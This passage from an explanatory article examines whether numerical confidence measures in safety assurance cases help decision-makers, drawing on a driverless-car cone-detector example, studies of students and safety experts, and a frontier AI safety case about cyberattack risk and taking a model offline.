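| The monitor would have caught a violation | It cannot locate cones hidden behind a lorry |
| The system has not changed | The manufacturer has fitted a new camera |

A Bayesian update based only on the counts would miss all of these, whereas a defeater leaves the claim unsupported until someone investigates.

If the investigation finds that a condition holds only partly, engineers can calculate how strongly the evidence still supports the claim, given the problem the defeater identified. For example, they can count ten correlated frames as two, allow for a monitor that misses half of the violations, or carry over some of the evidence from an earlier version. Salako and Muhammad propose using CBI in this way, to support numerical subclaims within a larger safety argument.

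Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend seeking a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which could reveal problems that more of the same testing would miss. Their reason is that new evidence raises confidence most when it would be expected if the claim were true but surprising if it were false. In the earlier example with a 0.9 prior probability of no fault, the next demand after 100 clean ones already has a 99.96 per cent chance of being clean, so another clean result hardly changes the probability that the system has no fault.

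The two approaches can still call for different responses to a failure. Zhao and colleagues describe a company whose vehicle has a fatal accident after a long clean record. No evidence points to a design fault, so the company attributes the accident to bad luck and asks to continue testing. With CBI, the company can calculate how many clean miles would restore its earlier confidence, but only if it keeps its original prior. With an open defeater, the company would have to show that the prior is still credible before those miles could count.

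## Whether the added detail helps those who decide

When a vehicle records a violation, someone has to decide whether it should keep driving, drive under restrictions or stop. A more detailed measure of confidence helps that person only if it leads to better decisions than a plain record of the violation would.

Graydon and Holloway looked for strong enough evidence that people could rely on the twelve techniques they examined when deciding whether to put a critical system into service, and found none. Several papers justified their techniques by the underlying theory instead. One listed desirable properties of its combination rule, such as giving a conclusion the same grade as its premises when the premises all have the same grade. Graydon and Holloway replied that other rules have these properties too and give different results. Two teams provided more direct evidence by gathering data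 from people.

### An experiment with students

In *Support for argument structures review and assessment*, Cyra and Górski (2011) compared their rules with human judgement. Their scale has six levels of confidence, from *lack of confidence* to *for sure*, and four decisions: *acceptable*, *tolerable*, *opposable* and *rejectable*. For example, an assessor might find a claim "with high confidence acceptable".

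The participants were 31 master's students in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument. Each student received five short arguments and judged the conclusion of each one ten times, each time with different assessments of the premises. The students then repeated ten of their 50 judgements, which showed how consistent their answers were.

Cyra and Górski excluded some participants. One had cheated, some had left questions unanswered, and others had given answers that seemed unreasonable, such as confidently accepting a conclusion whose premises deserved confident rejection. That left 24 questionnaires. Cyra and Górski used them to adjust the spacing of the grades until the rules matched the students' answers as closely as possible, and then measured the remaining differences. In the table, 1 is the distance between neighbouring grades:

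| Type of argument | Student's first and second answers: confidence | Student's first and second answers: decision | Student and rule: confidence | Student and rule: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate arguments for one conclusion | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Premises that each add some support | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Premises that are all necessary | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

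These are root-mean-square differences, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large differences. A typical student who chose *high* confidence the first time could easily have chosen *very high* or *low* the second time.

Cyra and Górski were too generous in concluding that the rules had done as well as the data allowed. They reasoned that the rules differed from the students by about as much as the students differed from themselves. But the difference between two answers contains two random errors, while that between an answer and a rule contains one. If the errors are independent and equally large, a rule that perfectly predicted each student's typical answer would differ from the actual answers by about 0.71 times as much as the students differed from themselves. For confidence in the second row, that would be 0.66 instead of 1.10. Some of the gap may reflect disagreement between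 students, which no single rule could reproduce.

Graydon and Holloway object that Cyra and Górski used the same answers to adjust the rules and to test them. The effect was probably small, since each rule had only six adjustable numbers and 300 to 500 answers to fit. A bigger limitation is that the answers for each rule came from six to ten people, who judged only five arguments. Experienced engineers might judge arguments differently, and Graydon and Holloway add that people in general may judge these examples wrongly.

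The students' inconsistency also limits how fine a useful scale can be. If the six levels of confidence were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, each step would be 0.2. The violation in the two-window log lowered the probability of the detector claim by only 0.04, so people judging the evidence by eye would probably not notice it reliably. A computer that counts frames gets 0.912 every time. Fine distinctions are therefore easier to justify for repeated observations than for judgements such as how much weight a subclaim deserves.

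### What practitioners think

Sunil Nair and colleagues, the other team with data, had developed a tool that calculates confidence in a piece of evidence from answers to questions about it. They gave a presentation to 21 safety experts and asked whether the approach would lead to more accurate assessments of safety evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

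Graydon and Holloway point out that people sometimes give the answers they think researchers want. The experts also had no data on how well the approach worked, so their opinions are weak evidence that it works. Experts might not learn from a presentation, for example, that the tool can give very high confidence in a hazard list that two incompetent engineers wrote and checked. One question in the tool is whether there is information about the engineers' competence, and a record of incompetence counts as a "yes".

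Wang, Guiochet and Motet (2017), in *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, also surveyed safety experts and called the result a preliminary validation of their formulas. Even if the formulas closely matched the experts' judgments, that would not show that the experts were right or that anyone made better decisions by using the formulas.

Interviews with practitioners give a less favourable picture. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees most often used peer review, searches for defeaters and checklists. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 of them viewed numerical methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. Some doubted that a single number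 could reliably represent qualitative information. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

At most two of the 19 interviewees mentioned any one of Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory or Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. Many of the critics may therefore have had little experience of the methods they rejected. Neither the interviews nor Nair and colleagues' survey shows whether numerical methods work.

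Several barriers help to explain why few people use these methods. They included extra work, poor guidance, subjectivity, results that were hard to interpret and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. The extra work can be considerable. Graydon and Holloway calculated that Nair and colleagues' technique adds at least 51 elements to the argument for every piece of evidence. Another technique requires nine probabilities and a table for every reasoning step, and a full safety case may have thousands of steps.

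### From confidence to action

Even a reliable measure of confidence has to lead to a decision. Nešić et al. (2021) describe the usual idea behind numerical methods, which is that people can treat a claim as true once the calculated belief in it exceeds a preset threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the probabilities of 0.953 and 0.912 in the two-window log lead to the same decision. A sceptic can therefore argue that applying the threshold discards the extra detail, and that a defeater with a well-chosen trigger would give the same answer with less work.

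Many techniques do not supply a threshold for how much confidence is enough to use the system. Graydon and Holloway ask how a reader should interpret a result of 80 per cent, which might be too little, just enough or more than enough.

One reply is that different actions need different thresholds. Suppose an operator can let a vehicle drive normally, slow it down near construction sites or take it off the road. The costs, in arbitrary units, might be:

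| Action | Cost if the detector claim is true | Cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Drive normally | 0 | 100 |
| Slow down near construction sites | 4 | 24 |
| Take the vehicle off the road | 8 | 8 |

If *d* is the probability that the claim is false, the expected loss is 100*d* for driving normally, 4 + 20*d* for slowing down and 8 for taking the vehicle off the road. To minimise expected loss, the operator should let the vehicle drive normally when *d* is below 0.05, slow it down when *d* is between 0.05 and 0.2, and take it off the road when *d* is above 0.2.

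Before deployment, the probability that the claim is true is 0.865, so the vehicle should start with the speed restriction. After the first window, the probability is 0.953, just high enough to lift the restriction. After the second, it is 0.912, so the restriction should return. A single threshold of 0.9 would give the same decision after both windows, although the best action differs.

Three grades would be enough to choose between three actions, so a continuous scale isn't necessary. Engineers could also write two defeaters, one that triggers slower driving and another that takes the vehicle off the road. The advantage of a probability is that the thresholds can change without anyone reassessing the evidence. If the operator assigned a loss of 12 instead of 8 to taking the vehicle off the road, perhaps because passengers would be stranded, it would take that action only when *d* exceeded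 0.4.

However, the costs in the example treat all false claims as equally bad. A detector that violates its threshold in 11 per cent of frames makes the claim false, but it is barely worse than one that does so in 9 per cent. An operator with the full distribution of violation rates could calculate the expected harm directly, without deciding whether the claim is true.

### Noticing a trend

Degrees of confidence can also show a problem developing before anyone has to act. Suppose each of the next two windows after the log also contains nine clean frames and one violation. The probability of the detector claim then changes as follows:

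| Window in operation | Probability of the claim | Two violations in a window refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.953 | No change |
| Second | 0.912 | No change |
| Third | 0.880 | No change |
| Fourth | 0.854 | No change |

An engineer watching the probability would see it fall three times in a row, while the rule that requires two violations in one window would give no warning. But this is partly because the rule doesn't count violations from earlier windows. A chart of total violations would show the same problem, and an engineer could understand it without knowing Bayesian statistics.

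A common scale is more useful when engineers compare claims. Three missed cones and two late braking manoeuvres are hard to compare as raw counts. If the missed cones lower the probability of one claim by 0.04 and the late braking lowers the probability of another by 0.30, the braking probably deserves attention first. This comparison works only if the probabilities mean roughly the same thing for both claims, and few people have checked whether they do.

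Confidence figures can be checked against outcomes. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case with confidence in a weather forecaster. If it was sunny on 19 of every 20 days when the forecaster predicted sun, people can be 95 per cent confident in the next forecast of sun. Engineers would similarly need to know how often claims given a confidence of 0.95 turned out to be true.

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for any method:

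- Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results.
- Different acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results.
- Systems with higher assessed confidence should have fewer accidents and incidents.

A method that always reported medium confidence would pass the first test perfectly, so passing that test alone would not be enough. The third test is hard to run because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. Runtime indicators attached to detailed claims could make it easier, since violations are much more common than accidents. Researchers could check, for example, whether a fall in confidence in the detector predicts more violations over the following month.

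### Choosing which doubts to investigate

Barrett and colleagues tried to assess confidence in a safety case for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The case argues that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it lacks the ability to help attackers. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a small, hypothetical part of this argument that had seven components.

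They found that to be 95 per cent confident in the overall claim, they would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component. The calculation multiplies the seven probabilities:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Adding the doubts gives almost the same answer. If the argument had 50 components, each would need about 99.9 per cent confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for judgements about future events.

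This result depends on the formulas, which Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend for general use. Barrett and colleagues note that the requirement might be less severe if several different arguments supported the same claim. But for components that must all be true, a better formula would not remove the problem unless the components tended to be true or false together.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities for individual components by adapting the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds. They replaced the experts with language models, which they argue makes the estimates reproducible and potentially easier to inspect than those of human experts. Reproducible estimates would help with Graydon and Holloway's first test, but they could still be wrong in the same way every time.

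Barrett and colleagues see more value in using numbers to set priorities. They rank defeaters by how much each could lower confidence in the top claim, how much it could damage the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right and how much effort it would take to resolve.

For the cone detector, suppose engineers have two doubts:

| Doubt | Chance that it is right | Fall in confidence if it is right | Days needed to investigate |
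|---|---|---|---|
| The detector fails in low sun | 30% | 0.10 | 10 |
| Some test images have wrong labels | 5% | 0.40 | 1 |

A simple way to combine these figures is to multiply the first two and divide by the number of days. The doubt about low sun scores 0.003 and the doubt about labels scores 0.02, so the engineers should check the labels first. This holds even if the chance of wrong labels is only 1 per cent, because the doubt about labels would still score 0.004. The score leaves out damage to the argument's logic, and such damage might justify investigating a low-scoring doubt first.

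This example shows why rough numbers can be good enough for ranking but not for approving a system. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby similarly see little significance in the absolute confidence figures for higher claims and recommend using them only for comparisons, such as deciding where more work would help most. On that view, a confidence of 0.95 in the top claim should not be enough to approve a system.

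Barrett and colleagues expect executives with limited technical knowledge to decide whether to deploy an AI system or shut it down, and recommend presenting confidence to them visually where possible. That may make the results easier to understand, but Graydon and Holloway worry that people trust precise-looking numbers more than they should, and a chart of a poor estimate could have the same effect.

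### Threats that appear after deployment

The safety case that Barrett and colleagues use also accounts for unforeseen attacks. In their example, the developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rests on three subclaims about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and following an emergency procedure. It also requires the developer to complete these steps one after another without delay.

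One defeater in the example is evidence that staff would not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. The developer may have tested the procedure successfully, but a test under calm conditions does not show what staff would do in a crisis, especially if shutting down the model would be expensive.

The example also includes an argument about the possible damage: no new type of attack has ever caused losses of more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so an attack using AI would not do so either. All these details are hypothetical, but the historical figure leaves out any damage done before detection, which could matter in a real case.

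Degrees of confidence add little to this kind of response. Once the developer has confirmed a serious new attack, it needs to act within days, and a clear trigger is enough. Degrees of confidence could help earlier, when the developer has several ambiguous reports and must decide which to investigate, or later, when it must decide whether a revised safety case is strong enough to justify putting the model back online.

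### A good overall record with a local failure

An operator may also need more than a single overall measure of safety. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has covered many millions of miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Several of its cars then drive into a section of freeway closed for construction. Nobody is hurt, but the regulator bars the fleet from freeways and lets it continue on city streets.

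The favourable and unfavourable evidence can both be sound because they concern different claims. The crash statistics support the claim that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do, while the incidents count against the claim that the cars respond correctly to freeway closures. Nobody is hurt in these incidents, so they do not appear in the injury statistics, however many miles those statistics cover.

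The regulator's response falls between full approval and a complete shutdown. Choosing it requires knowing only which part of the service the incidents concern, not a probability. A finer measure could be more useful in deciding when to let the cars back onto freeways, provided it counted the cars' encounters with closures. Millions of uneventful miles would be little evidence of how the cars handle closures if they had encountered only a few.
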